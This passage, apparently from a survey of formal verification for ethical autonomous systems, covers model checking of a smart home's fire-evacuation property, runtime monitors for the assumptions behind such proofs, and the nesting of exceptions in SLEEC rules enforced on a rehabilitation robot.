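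As with ETHAN, the model checker tries every possible input to the decision-maker. For JUNO, the inputs are the truth values of the guards and of the conditions in the inference rules, and the checker explores every sequence in which these can change. The case study mentions seven facts that can be true or false: whether it is day, whether it is night, whether people are awake, whether there is a fire, whether the children are noisy, whether a parent wants to watch television, and whether a parent wants to wrap presents. If all seven varied freely, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations in each cycle and 128³ = 2,097,152 sequences over three cycles.

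The checker can avoid following most of these separately, because many lead to the same state. The default model helps because JUNO rebuilds its model in every cycle, so its next choice depends on its current beliefs and not on the contexts it passed through before. Some combinations are also impossible, such as day and night at the same time. A proof that includes them is still valid and covers more than it needs to, but including them could produce a counterexample that would never happen.

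The property that the team checked was:

□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))

B(fire) means that "fire" is among the agent's beliefs, and D(evacuate) means that the agent has attempted to evacuate the house. The full formula means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The model checker proved this automatically for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent.

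The Kantian result probably depends on the utilities as well. The Kantian test alone does not require a home to evacuate, just as it does not require the man to rescue the drowning woman, so the utilitarian reasoner has to pick evacuation from the permitted actions. The result also does not carry over to other ethical theories. With JUNO, under the doctrine of double effect, the team encountered the smart home that would not evacuate.

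Dennis and colleagues do not report how long the proofs took or how many states the checker visited. They say the method of updating the model scales well because JUNO has to consider each context only once per cycle, but this concerns the running agent. For the model checker, each additional independent fact can double the number of combinations, and a real home would have many more than seven such facts.

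### A counterexample for the user

If the property fails, the counterexample is a sequence of contexts, which helps someone who has just edited the encoding and cannot see what is wrong with it.

Suppose a parent changes the television context so that quiet children are worth 100. This works well for weeks, but then a fire breaks out while the children are noisy and the parent wants to watch television. Turning on the console scores 100 − 1 = 99, while evacuating scores 50 for the residents' safety, so the utilitarian agent turns on the console. The model checker would find this combination before any fire occurred, and would show the parent that the failure occurs only when fire, noise and television coincide.

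The Kantian agent would pass this test because it refuses to use the children for the sake of the television. However, it would fail if the parent made the same change to the present-wrapping context, because the Kantian test permits the console there and the utilitarian reasoner would then prefer 99 to 50.

The parent could repair the encoding by making quiet worth less than safety, or by narrowing the guard to "wants to watch television and there is no fire". The counterexample does not show which repair is better. Narrowing the guard fixes the fire case but leaves the value of 100 in place, where it could outweigh the next danger added to the model.

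### From beliefs to a real fire

The evacuation property is about a belief, so the proof does not cover a fire that the home fails to detect. JUNO also treats any statement missing from its beliefs as false. If the smoke detector's battery is flat, the home acts as if there were no fire, not as if it were uncertain, and may turn on the console in a burning house without violating the property. Dennis lists "situational awareness", getting the information that ethical reasoning needs, among the open questions in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*.

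Other properties require only that the agent attempt an evacuation, which might consist of sounding an alarm and unlocking the front door. The agent satisfies such a property even if the lock jams or a deaf resident doesn't hear the alarm. Engineers would need separate evidence that alarms wake people and that doors open.

The formula also sets no deadline for evacuating. This agent probably delays no longer than one cycle, because the checker's sequences should include one in which the agent detects a fire in a single cycle and never again. The agent has no reason to evacuate when it believes there is no fire, so it can satisfy the formula on that sequence only by evacuating in the same cycle. But a cycle has no fixed length. The home in the team's simplest example checks its surroundings every ten minutes, which is often enough for saving electricity but far too slow for a fire.

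The checker covers only combinations of the contexts on the list. It can make "fire" true or false at any point, but it cannot add "gas leak". If nobody has written a guard for gas, the home will behave during a leak as it would on an ordinary evening, and may switch on the lights. The property itself can also be wrong for a situation that nobody considered. If the fire is in the stairwell of a block of flats, people may be safer behind a closed door, but the formula still requires the home to send them out.

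The result still has value despite these limits, which would apply to most proofs about a decision-maker. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan describe machine ethics as characterised by toy examples. They argue that the field has concentrated on moral dilemmas and neglected basic moral competence, such as whether a household robot will interrupt its task to deal with an emergency. JUNO's house is a toy example, but its evacuation property concerns basic competence, and almost anyone could agree with it.

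In the 2021 paper's ethics statement, Dennis and colleagues also warn, unusually directly, that the approach assumes some person or group can provide an encoding that captures what stakeholders value. They ask who counts as a stakeholder, who is left out, when society's values should override an individual's, and what protects people if the encoding is inadequate. They have no technical answer to these questions. In the case study, for example, the children have no say in how much their enjoyment counts.

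They also point out that the same technique could produce unethical behaviour that depends on context. A manufacturer could, for example, write a guard for "an inspector is present" and have the home respect people's privacy only then. They think that clear, readable encodings make this harder to get away with, but do not claim to prevent it. They worry most that people will mistake such work for a complete solution.

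### When contexts disagree

The MCAPL Project distributes JUNO together with the team's model checker. Other researchers have since applied model checking to similar problems. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) classify an autonomous system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and test experimentally whether checking them is computationally feasible. According to *Formal Raising*, their approach also covers changes in the environment and several agents at once, and uses an uncrewed aircraft as the example.

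Dennis and colleagues named conflicting contexts as a question for further work. JUNO's consistency condition excludes such conflicts but does not resolve them. If one resident wants the hall light on at night and another wants it off, JUNO cannot accept both contexts, so the designer has to resolve the conflict before the system runs.

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, let people contradict themselves and work out what they now want. In their example, Karli tells an assistant not to share her medical records. After getting married, she says that it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. Each instruction has a context, a behaviour and a status, such as "impermissible". When instructions conflict, the system compares how general the behaviours are and which instruction came later. If it assumes that everything is forbidden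 by default, a permission holds unless one of two things defeats it:

- a later prohibition that covers everything the permission covers;
- a prohibition, earlier or later, that covers the behaviour in question but only part of what the permission covers.

Karli's permission about prescriptions therefore creates an exception to her earlier ban. If she later repeats that nobody may see her records, her husband loses access again. Olson and colleagues prove that their rules handle the different kinds of conflict this way, so the system never infers that a behaviour is both permissible and impermissible in the same context.

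This works well for medical records, but it could be dangerous in a smart home. Suppose the residents say "wake us if there is a fire" in January and "do not wake us at night" in March. Both instructions are about waking them, so neither behaviour is more general and the later instruction takes precedence. In a fire at night, the system would not be allowed to wake them. If the instructions had come in the opposite order, the system would be allowed to wake them but not required to, because Olson and colleagues treat an obligation only as permission to act.

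*Formal Raising* ranks general properties instead of making exceptions for particular contexts. Protection of life is set at 100, avoidance of serious harm at 90 and privacy at 40. If keeping a secret would cause serious harm, the program ranks disclosure above secrecy, without any rule about emergencies. A home built this way would put life above sleep in every fire, whatever the residents said in March. When two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide, so that a person can step in.

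A fixed ranking has more trouble with the lights. The stakes are no higher at night than in the evening, yet people want the lights on at one time and off at the other. A designer would have to include the time of day in the test for whether a dark room violates a property. The system would still depend on context, but residents would be less likely to notice.

JUNO's contexts change the encoding but keep the same ethical theory. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) let the context change how much weight each theory gets. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a scarce supply of insulin in another. A rule to help people in immediate danger favours the patient. A utilitarian calculation favours the insulin if the blockade will last, but the robot lacks the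 time and computing power to predict reliably whether it will. Szabo and Modgil therefore give the utilitarian theory less weight, but only for the action whose consequences are hard to predict.

This has a strange effect. Suppose that two theories score two actions as follows, and that the context has shifted the weights for action A from half and half to 0.9 and 0.1:

| | Duty-based score | Utilitarian score | Weighted total |
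|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 2 | 10 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 |
| Action B | 1 | 9 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 |

Both theories prefer A, but B has the higher total. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that every theory prefers should also win overall. Szabo and Modgil compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses in the combined data, and they do not think it is necessarily a fault. But it would complicate verification, because a home that weighted its theories this way could have no bug in its code and still violate a property that seems sensible to require of any system: "If every theory prefers evacuation, the home evacuates."

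## Detecting when the assumptions behind a proof fail

The evacuation proof covers every sequence of the listed contexts, but residents get out of a burning house only if the smoke detector works and they respond to the alarm. Engineers can write such conditions into the proof with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they divide a system into components and prove something about each one, assuming that the others behave in a certain way.

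The basic statement is a triple, ⟨A, M, P⟩. It means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies assumption A, the whole system has property P. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the simplest rule for combining such statements:

1. Prove ⟨A, M₁, P⟩: the first component guarantees P if A holds.
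2. Prove ⟨true, M₂, A⟩: the second component satisfies A, with no assumptions of its own.
3. Conclude that M₁ and M₂ together have property P.

In a care robot, M₁ might be the decision rules, P the property "if the person falls, the robot calls for help", and A the assumption "the classifier reports every fall". A model checker can handle the first step. The second step is harder because M₂ consists of a camera, a neural network and the lighting at the time.

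If A is false, the triple is still true but provides no evidence about P. Some tools generate a robot's behaviour from a specification of the form "if A, then P", and *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) shows that the generated system may be able to meet the specification by making A false. For example, a care robot might have to ensure that someone drinks enough, on the assumption that they do whatever it reminds them to do. If the robot speaks too quietly for them to hear, the assumption is false, so the robot meets its specification while the person goes thirsty. The paper proposes searching for positions from which the system can force the assumption to fail, then rewording the assumption until none remain.

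### Turning the assumption into an alarm

If engineers cannot prove A in advance, they can check it during operation. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, verify "if A, then G" before deployment, where G is the guarantee, and then add a monitor for A. The full specification becomes:

(A → G) ∧ (¬A → alarm)

Their example is a program that adds up the distance travelled from a list of GPS readings. The assumption is that each line contains a time, a latitude and a longitude, that the coordinates are within their normal ranges, and that the times never go backwards. They wrote the program in two ways, one reading number by number and the other line by line. Both are correct for input that satisfies the assumption, and both have the same monitor, but they respond differently when the input format changes:

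| Change | Reads number by number | Reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| Each line gains an altitude | Misreads the data, and the monitor probably raises a stream of alarms | Ignores the altitude and gives the right distance |
| The line breaks disappear | Gives the right distance | Reads only the first point and gives a wrong distance, with no alarm |

The silent failure happens because the monitor checks the values that the program receives from its input library, not the raw data. The library returns one valid point and discards the rest. Sokolsky and colleagues check in advance that input satisfying the assumption never triggers an alarm, but this does not rule out missed alarms. They suggest adding the number of points to the end of the data or putting the monitor inside the library.

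A care robot could easily have the same problem. Suppose it reads a pressure mat under the mattress through software that repeats the last value when a cable comes loose. Every reading is plausible, so a monitor that sees only the software's output would find nothing wrong, even if the person were lying on the floor.

### A robot that brakes when its proof lapses

*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) examines one assumption in both the proof and the running system. A simulated service robot makes deliveries while an obstacle moves towards it. The property to be verified is "passive safety", meaning no collision occurs while the robot is moving.

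They modelled the robot and the obstacle as timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks. The robot can be idle, accelerating, driving, braking or stopped. The obstacle picks a new speed at random for each move, up to a maximum. The robot starts to brake when the obstacle comes within this distance:

robot's braking distance + obstacle's maximum speed × robot's braking time + buffer

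Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 m/s, needs 2 seconds to stop and has a buffer of 0.1 m. The paper simply multiplies speed by braking time to get the braking distance. If we assume the obstacle moves at no more than 0.2 m/s, the robot starts braking when the obstacle is 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5 m away. A model checker can then prove that the robot is stationary whenever an obstacle is directly in front of it. But a person walking at 1 m/s covers 2 m while the robot is braking, so the two would meet before the robot stopped.

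The monitor therefore compares the obstacle's observed speed with the assumed maximum. If the obstacle is faster, the robot brakes as soon as it detects this, without waiting for the usual distance. In the example above, the robot has enough room to brake if it detects the person 4 m away, but not 2 m away.

In the tests, the team kept the assumed maximum obstacle speed at 0.2 m/s and varied the obstacle's real speed and the radius within which the robot reacted. The robot avoided collisions under more conditions than the proof covered, but it still collided when the obstacle moved much faster than assumed. It also collided when the radius was too small, even if the obstacle kept to the assumed speed. The proof therefore also assumed a large enough radius, but the monitor checked only the obstacle's speed.

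An alarm about a broken speed assumption shows only that the proof no longer covers the run. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe the broken assumption as showing that the safety property is violated, but many of their own runs with a faster obstacle ended without a collision. The tested code also differed from the verified model, because the team translated the model by hand and left out lane changes.

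### Monitoring the model of the environment

A proof that rests on fewer assumptions leaves fewer to monitor. Dennis and Fisher recommended letting the model checker try every combination of things an agent might perceive, as the JUNO team later did. But this takes time, and some programs are safe only if certain combinations never occur.

In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) verified a cruise-control agent with and without assumptions about the driver. The agent perceives whether accelerating is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Assuming that the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe leaves 10. The property they proved was roughly that, once the car has believed it is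 safe, it will always either come to believe so again or be braking. The assumptions reduced the proof from 949 states and about 19 minutes to 355 states and under 5 minutes.

The team wrote the assumptions as a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. They generated both the environment for the model checker and the monitor for the running system from this formula. After each event, the monitor computes which events may come next, and it reports an error if any other event occurs. Using the same formula for both prevents engineers from proving the system under one set of assumptions and monitoring a slightly different set, although the team had not yet proved that the two generated versions always match.

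Next they changed the agent so that it could no longer override the driver. The property was now false in general, since a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from braking, but it was still provable under the assumption that drivers never do this. In a motorway simulation, the team accelerated in unsafe conditions and caused a crash. The monitor logged the violation as it happened but did nothing to prevent the crash.

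Engineers can use such a monitor during testing to find wrong assumptions, correct them and repeat the proof. Ferrando and colleagues recommend that a violation after deployment should hand control to a human or a failsafe system, or trigger fresh reasoning about safety. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, adds that a violation is not always dangerous, because a car may cope with a driver who presses both pedals. It leaves distinguishing harmless violations from dangerous ones to future work. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) adds a more user-friendly language for describing the environment and a second case, a simulated Mars rover.

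This monitor, like the one for GPS readings, observes the world only indirectly. It checks the beliefs that the car's software derives from its sensors, so if a sensor wrongly reports that accelerating is safe, the monitor classifies the driver's behaviour as matching the assumptions.

### When nobody can be sure that an assumption holds

A monitor can compare a speed with 0.2 m/s, but it often cannot directly observe whether an assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses monitors that estimate the probability that each assumption holds, and combines the estimates into a confidence that the proof applies. The monitors need to be calibrated, so that when a monitor gives a probability of 0.8, the assumption holds about 80% of the time.

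If a proof needs two independent assumptions, the natural way to combine the confidence in each is to multiply, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Averaging would be dangerous, because 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5 even though one of the necessary assumptions has probably failed. Multiplying can be too cautious when assumptions fail for the same reason. For example, a proof might assume that someone can hear the robot and can reach the door, each with a 90% chance of holding. If the same illness would prevent both, the chance that both hold may also be 90%, while multiplying gives 81%.

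An alarm is useful only if losing the assumptions usually means losing safety. Ruchkin and colleagues express this with two numbers:

- e₁ is the most likely it can be that a run is safe when it falls outside the engineers' model altogether;
- e₂ is the most likely it can be that a run is safe when the model includes it but the assumptions do not.

They prove that when the assumptions fail, the chance that the run is still safe is at most e₁ + e₂. For example, if e₁ is 0.05 and e₂ is 0.10, at most 15% of runs that violate the assumptions are safe. If 40 of 100 such runs fall outside the model and 60 inside it, at most 2 of the 40 (5%) and 6 of the 60 (10%) are safe, for a total of 8, which is within the bound of 15. The bound means that at least 85% of violations lead to a failure, so an alarm deserves attention. If the assumptions are much stricter than necessary, most violations are harmless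 and e₂ might be 0.9. The bound is then 0.95, which gives almost no reason to act on an alarm.

The monitor's calibration error, e₃, adds to this. If e₃ is also 0.05, the confidence differs from the true chance of safety by at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.20 on average, though a single reading may be further off. Overconfidence is easier to limit. The proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so the chance of safety is at least as high as the chance that they hold. A monitor that never overstates the second chance therefore cannot overstate the first, whatever e₁ and e₂ are.

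The team tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. For the car, the two monitors had average errors of 0.285 and 0.241 in predicting safety, and multiplying their outputs reduced the error to 0.129. For the underwater vehicle, the product had an error of 0.107, only slightly below the better monitor's 0.111.

### The weakest assumption about a neural network

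When a component is a neural network, engineers may not know what to assume about it. Requiring it to be right every time is unrealistic and usually unnecessary. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead compute the weakest assumption, which permits exactly the sequences of outputs that keep the rest of the system safe.

The case study is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it. In the simplest version, each estimate has three possible values, giving nine possible combinations.

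The team first checked that the aircraft was safe if the network was always correct. They then let the network output anything, found every run that ended in an error, and worked backwards to the outputs that made the error unavoidable. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right. Three of the nine estimates are safe because the controller responds to each by turning left, which is the correct command. One of these estimates is correct, one wrongly places the aircraft in the centre, and one wrongly has it pointing straight ahead.

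The aircraft's true position is unavailable to a monitor, so the team computed a stricter assumption that can be checked from the estimates alone. This assumption had 7 states, while the model of the controller and the aircraft had 99. With 303 possible estimates, the assumption had 301 states and the model had 92,709, and the computation took about 82 seconds.

If the network breaks the assumption, the monitor aborts the run. Using error rates from 11,108 images, the team confirmed that the monitored aircraft never left the safe range in their model. However, the probability of an abort approached 1 as runs became longer, though it rose more slowly with a more accurate network. For example, a 1% chance of aborting at each step gives a 63% chance of aborting within 100 steps. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the system being able to stop.

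The method would probably work poorly for a robot that watches for falls. The aircraft starts from a known position and its commands determine where it goes next, so a sequence of estimates can show that it is safe. A person can fall at any moment, whatever the robot has done. If the monitor receives only the classifier's output, "no fall" is never certain to be safe, and only a classifier that reports a fall every time would satisfy the weakest assumption. Engineers would need a second source of information, such as a floor sensor or the person's answer when the robot asks if they are all right.

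### Recovering without stopping

Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, let a robot repair its plan after a violation. The robot starts with a strategy that a program has generated from the task, the robot's skills and assumptions about the environment. At each step, a monitor checks the assumptions. If one fails, the system goes through these steps:

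1. It stops the current skill.
2. It relaxes the assumption just enough to allow what has happened.
3. It tries to generate a new strategy from the current position.
4. If no strategy exists, it searches for new skills that would make one possible, and a motion planner works out how to perform them.
5. If the search finds nothing, it gives up and informs the user.

In a demonstration, a mobile robot carried a cup between two tables. It first had to move a block out of the way. The specification assumed that a stone would stay still, but someone moved the stone to where the block was meant to go. The system took 0.4 seconds to relax the assumption, 16 seconds to find a skill for putting the block elsewhere, and 1.1 seconds to generate a new strategy. Later, the cup became empty while the robot was carrying it to a table where only full cups were allowed. The system found two new movements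 in 10.7 seconds and sent the robot back.

The new strategy has a new proof, which holds only under the relaxed assumption. Step 2 allows only the exact change the robot has observed, so if the stone moves somewhere else, the robot must repeat the process. The 17.5-second delay hardly matters for a cup but might matter a good deal for someone who is choking.

The search for new skills is also limited only by the constraints that people have written down. If an obstacle blocks the hallway in a home, a route through an occupied bathroom may satisfy the task. A robot that invents new ways to reach its goals needs its ethical rules in the specification, where the repair cannot relax them.

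### From safety to ethics

These studies mostly concern physical safety, but their logic applies to any property that engineers can write as a formula. A monitor could check the factual assumptions behind a privacy rule in much the same way, although the quantities involved are harder to measure. Estimating e₂, for example, requires counting how often a robot behaves acceptably after an assumption fails. A simulator can count collisions, but people would have to judge whether the robot was intrusive, and they might disagree.

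Assumptions can also conceal ethical questions. The changed cruise control left the driver in charge, and the team could prove it safe only by assuming that drivers never accelerate dangerously. Similarly, a care robot that obeys every request could be proved harmless by assuming that nobody asks for anything harmful. Such an assumption settles the conflict between obeying people and protecting them by making them responsible for the outcome, and it is most likely to fail for people who are confused and most need protection.

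An alarm about a failed assumption may mean little. Winikoff assumes that people do whatever the robot reminds them to do, so someone who refuses a single glass of water violates the assumption. The person has every right to refuse, and the robot has done nothing wrong by offering. The person may also have had a cup of tea with a neighbour, so a sensible response would be to check how much they have drunk.

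Stopping, the usual fallback, can itself cause an ethical failure. A stationary delivery robot satisfies passive safety completely, but a care robot also has duties to act, such as calling for help in an emergency, and it breaks them by shutting down. If it shuts down because its camera has failed, and the person it looks after then falls, it cannot call for help. It would be better to choose a separate fallback for each assumption. A robot with a failed camera could stop driving but still listen for calls and keep its telephone working, while a robot whose reminders no longer work could tell a carer. Each fallback then needs its own proof, with assumptions that do not depend on the part that has failed.

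Handing control to a human also assumes that somebody is available, understands the situation and is someone the user wants involved. The woman who does not want her son to know about her trips to the shops would not want the system to send him live video of her living room every time a sensor develops a fault.

The absence of an alarm is evidence only about assumptions that somebody wrote down and the monitor can observe. Aniculaesei's robot collided within its assumed speed limit because nobody was monitoring the reaction radius. The designers of a home robot may have assumed without noticing that the resident lives alone, understands the robot's language or is the only one giving it orders. A systematic inventory of assumptions would help, and *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) takes up that task for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. With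 an inventory, a monitor can be designed to check that only the resident gives orders, but checking that she still wants what she wanted last year is much harder, because she may have changed her mind without doing anything that a sensor could detect.

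## Enforcing ethical rules while the system runs

A monitor can raise an alarm when the assumption behind a proof fails, and an enforcer then uses a set of rules to determine what the robot does next. Arkin's ethical governor mainly blocked actions, while enforcers built on SLEEC rules can also require new ones, such as alerting a nurse.

### Rules with exceptions

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, proposed SLEEC rules as a way to turn broad principles such as dignity into instructions that engineers can implement. Their main example is a robot that helps people to dress at home. The process has five stages:

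1. Choose the principles that matter in the robot's setting. Sources include law, professional codes, local custom and moral philosophy, such as W. D. Ross's list of seven basic duties.
2. Match the principles to the robot's capabilities, and write a preliminary rule wherever a principle bears on something the robot can do.
3. Ask users, carers, lawyers and other stakeholders what concerns the rule raises.
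4. Look for conflicts between these concerns and try to resolve them.
5. Add exceptions to the rule, then return to stage 3, because an exception may raise concerns of its own.

The process ends when nobody raises a new concern. One rule that came out of it concerns curtains:

- when the user asks the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them;
- unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why;
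- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

The first line is the default rule, and the other two are hedge clauses. Stakeholders who approve this rule approve a response to a situation, so they do not have to work out how a reasoner will combine a set of utilities. That was the difficulty with the smart home that would not evacuate.

Townsend and colleagues warn that a set of privacy rules captures only some features of privacy. They also warn that stakeholders may never agree on how to resolve some conflicts, and will then need a policy for proceeding without agreement. They do not expect the robot to have empathy, so its designers have to supply it.

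### The meaning of "unless"

Engineers need one exact meaning for such a rule. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, look for it in ordinary English. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she is not in Rome. It also seems to mean that she stays away if she is in Rome, but a speaker could add "though she may join remotely from there" without contradiction. So "unless" settles only one of the two cases. In a SLEEC rule, "in which case" settles the other:

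"φ unless ψ, in which case χ" means (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

With several exceptions, Troquard and colleagues put each one inside the exception before it. If C₀ is the condition that triggers the rule, C₁ and C₂ are the conditions of the exceptions, and O₀ to O₂ are the obligations, the brackets go like this:

when C₀ then (O₀ unless C₁, in which case (O₁ unless C₂, in which case O₂))

Applying the definition twice gives three statements:

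- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

Obligation Oᵢ applies when all the conditions from C₀ to Cᵢ hold and Cᵢ₊₁ does not. The final obligation applies when every condition holds. A program checks the conditions in order and stops at the first one that fails, so it reaches the second exception only if the first one holds.

In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention another way to place the brackets:

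when C₀ then ((O₀ unless C₁, in which case O₁) unless C₂, in which case O₂)

Under this reading, the second exception applies whenever C₀ and C₂ hold, whether or not C₁ does. If several exceptions hold, the last one takes precedence. Many people would probably read a list of exceptions this way. Both readings give the same result for the curtain rule. If the user is dressed but highly distressed, the nested reading uses the default and this one uses the last exception, but the robot opens the curtains in both cases.

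Once the rules are written in logic, standard solvers can derive the robot's obligations from them. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules implies an obligation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set. An enforcer mostly avoids this problem if it has a definite value for each condition and the obligations are simple actions, because it then only has to evaluate the conditions.

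Missing values are a bigger practical worry, because the team's logic programs treat any missing fact as false. If the camera fails to report that the user is dressed, the program infers that they are undressed and keeps the curtains closed, which is cautious. But if the distress detector fails, the program also keeps the curtains closed when the user is undressed and highly distressed, even though the last exception is meant for that case.

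### From rules to orders

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, a working enforcer for SLEEC rules. The case study is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. The robot guides patients through exercises, reminds them about meals, and receives heart-rate, activity and glucose data from their smartwatches. Nine SLEEC rules govern its behaviour. Some apply only within a scope, such as training time or mealtime.

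The enforcer follows a standard design for self-adapting software known as the MAPE-K loop, after its four steps and the knowledge they share:

1. **Monitor.** The enforcer collects sensor data and converts them into the conditions that appear in the rules. For example, a temperature of 26 °C or more becomes "the room is too warm".
2. **Analyse.** It works out which rules apply, and which clause of each.
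3. **Plan.** It produces the resulting obligations, with any delay or deadline. A deadline can come with a fallback, such as "wake the patient within five minutes, otherwise alert a nurse".
4. **Execute.** It translates the obligations into tasks and sends them to the robot's own task manager, which carries them out in place of whatever it had planned.

The analysis and planning happen inside an abstract state machine, a formal model that a computer can run directly. In each step, the machine evaluates all the rules and applies their results simultaneously. Two rules could therefore produce incompatible orders, such as opening and closing the same door, so engineers list combinations that must never occur. Before deployment, they run the model on random inputs to look for such conflicts, and a separate check finds rules that can never apply.

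The enforcer runs the same model that the engineers checked. This avoids one source of error that affected Aniculaesei and colleagues' delivery robot, whose code was translated by hand from the verified model. The model can still misrepresent what stakeholders meant by a plain-English rule.

De Sanctis and colleagues divide the ethically relevant states of the system into three regions:

- In the ethics-respectful region, no rule applies, on the assumption that the rule set is complete.
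- In the ethics-critical region, at least one rule applies, and there are corrective actions that would bring the system back to the respectful region.
- In the ethics-disregarding region, the system's behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back.

A system is "ethics enforceable" if, after any change of state, there is a set of obligations that would return the system to the respectful region once the robot fulfils them.

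Even a routine task can put the system in the critical region. A patient who is ready for lunch triggers the rule about delivering meals, and the system stays in the critical region until the food arrives. The disregarding region is more serious. A system can enter it by having no rules, by failing to carry out an obligation, or by encountering a situation its rules do not cover. An enforcer could detect a failed obligation, but it cannot detect a gap in the rules, because it cannot distinguish a situation with no applicable rule from the respectful region.

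Enforceability also depends on people. A patient may stay in his chair despite a robot's encouragement, and a nurse it alerts may be busy elsewhere. To show that the rules can be enforced, designers must therefore make assumptions about how patients and staff will respond, and these assumptions may be wrong.

### A patient stops exercising

The team's running example is rule S2, which applies during training:

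- when the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute;
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages them;
- unless it has already encouraged them, in which case it asks on its screen how they want to go on;
- unless they have physical problems from the exercises, in which case it tells them that it is suspending the session and alerts a nurse.

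The paper describes the last clause as taking priority over the others, but its code uses the nested reading. For a patient who is not exercising, the three remaining conditions give 2³ = 8 cases, and the two readings disagree on half of them:

| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problems | Nested reading (the code) | Last true exception wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next exercise | Next exercise |
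| Yes | No | No | Encourage | Encourage |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the patient | Ask the patient |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert a nurse | Alert a nurse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage | Alert a nurse |
| No | No | Yes | Next exercise | Alert a nurse |
| No | Yes | Yes | Next exercise | Alert a nurse |
| No | Yes | No | Next exercise | Ask the patient |

Suppose a patient completes all her squats, sits down and tells the robot that her knee hurts. She has done enough repetitions, so the first exception does not apply and the program never checks the one about physical problems. A minute later, the robot shows her the next exercise. Under the nested reading, the robot alerts a nurse in only one of the four cases with physical problems.

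De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately ordered the exceptions so that the robot tries encouragement before it checks for physical problems. They want to avoid interrupting a session when somebody merely lacks motivation. This order makes some sense for a patient who stops early, although the robot will urge an injured patient to carry on before it alerts anyone. It does not make sense for the woman with the sore knee, who finished her squats and showed no lack of motivation.

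According to the paper, the robot's default mission logic should handle severe physical problems, outside the SLEEC rules. This is reasonable, since an emergency response should not depend on how someone nested a list of exceptions. However, the robot's task manager carries out the enforcer's orders in place of its own plans. If the mission logic has planned a call for help and the enforcer orders the robot to encourage the patient, the encouragement might replace the call. The robot would need a way to stop the enforcer from overriding its emergency response, which the paper does not describe.

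Switching to the other reading would not fix S2. Suppose a patient stops early, the robot encourages him, and he finishes the set. The robot should then take him to the next exercise, as it does under the nested reading. Under the other reading, it asks him how he wants to go on, although nothing is wrong.

A better repair would take injuries out of the list. S2 could apply only to patients without physical problems, and a separate rule could suspend the session and alert a nurse whenever a patient has such a problem. Injuries would then lead to the same response under both readings. The new rule would also protect patients who keep exercising through pain, whereas S2 applies only after a patient has stopped.

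The mealtime rule, S5, has a similar but more dangerous fault. By default, the robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat. The exceptions are, in order, that the patient is asleep, in REM sleep (the stage in which most vivid dreams occur), or at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). Under the nested reading, the risk of hypoglycaemia makes the robot alert a nurse only if the patient is in REM sleep. If a patient at risk is awake, the robot only reminds them to eat. If they are in another stage of sleep, it gives them a gentle wake-up call and alerts a nurse only if this has not worked within five minutes.

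### Testing the enforcer

To test whether the enforcer applied its nine rules correctly, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions and worked out the expected obligations for each from the SLEEC semantics. The enforcer ran on a separate workstation. A small wheeled robot sent it the simulated conditions and recorded the orders it returned. The orders matched the expected obligations in all 750 cases.

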